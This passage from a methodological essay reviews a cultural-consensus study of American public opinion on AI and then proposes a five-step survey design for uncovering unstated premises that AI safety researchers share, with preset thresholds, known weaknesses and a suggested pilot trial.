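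At least one study has applied consensus analysis to AI governance. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through the Lens of Cultural Consensus*, analyzed a September 2021 survey of 2,105 American adults. The questions covered how well regulated AI was, whom people trusted to set standards, and how much they worried about AI becoming uncontrollable. Gürkan and Suchow extended the consensus model to estimate the number of belief groups from the data. They found no single American consensus but four groups, ranging in size from 166 to 1,217 people.

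One of the four groups was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. The groups may therefore reflect people's general feelings about AI as much as separate sets of beliefs. Many of the questions also asked about attitudes, and Romney and colleagues thought data on preferences would need a different kind of model.

### A study for AI safety researchers

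The published Q methodology and consensus analysis studies described above looked at what civil servants, university researchers and the public think about AI. The accounts of the two planning methods are about companies and the Army. None of this work tested which premises AI safety researchers share, though an AI company may have used one of the planning methods privately.

A study that combined the methods could have five steps:

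1. **Collect reasons before showing anyone a statement.** About 120 alignment researchers would estimate the risk from AI and explain their estimate in their own words. They would also answer a version of RAND's question: they have been asleep for 30 years and must guess whether people still control the future, after asking ten yes-or-no questions. The questions that nobody asks may be as revealing as the ones they do.
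2. **Have outsiders add to the list.** Economists, AI ethicists and machine learning researchers would read the explanations and some published research plans. They would write down what each argument needs but does not state. Some would work backwards from the conclusion that the risk is high and others from the conclusion that it is low.
3. **Measure agreement.** A few weeks later, the researchers would mark about 40 of the resulting statements true or false and predict their colleagues' answers. The outsiders would answer too, as a comparison group.
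4. **Ask for the risk if each premise is false.** To save time, each researcher would do this for ten premises picked at random, so each premise would get about 30 answers.
5. **Ask when respondents last saw the premise argued.** They would name the article or conversation if they could. Someone would then check whether the article argues for the premise or just relies on it.

The organizers would set the thresholds in advance. For example, they might count a premise as an unexamined assumption if at least 85 percent of the researchers accepted it, fewer than 10 percent had mentioned it in the first step, and fewer than 20 percent could name an argument for it. They might call the assumption critical if denying it also cut the median risk estimate by at least half. These numbers are arbitrary, but setting them early would keep the organizers from choosing whichever ones produced a discovery.

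The third step has the best evidence. In the general knowledge test, the students' estimated competence correlated at 0.93 with their scores from the real answer key, and metasurveys have repeatedly found gaps between what people believe and what their colleagues expect. The experiments on dialectical inquiry give the second step some support, but they used rival groups within one population. The case for outsiders relies mainly on RAND's experience.

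The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional estimates like those in the fourth step. Its participants changed their answers about warning shots a lot when they thought for longer, so the organizers should ask again about the few premises that seem to matter most. Answers to open questions have included ideas that survey designers missed, but treating silence in the first step as evidence that a premise is unexamined is a proposal. The fifth step is also a proposal, and it depends on people's memories.

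The biggest problem is that people also leave assumptions unstated because they are too obvious to mention. The premise that electricity will keep working would meet every threshold in the study. Everybody accepts it, nobody brings it up, few could name a recent argument for it, and risk estimates would fall without it. To exclude these premises, the organizers could keep only those that at least a few informed outsiders reject. That would make the results more useful, but the study would then miss any mistaken premise that the outsiders also accept.

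A small trial could show whether the full study is worth running. The organizers could give outsiders a set of AI safety papers from before 2019, ask them to list the unstated premises, and check whether the list includes any that critics later attacked. The outsiders would have the benefit of hindsight, because most people have now used a chatbot that understands what they mean. If they still found none of those premises, it would be hard to justify asking 120 researchers for their time.
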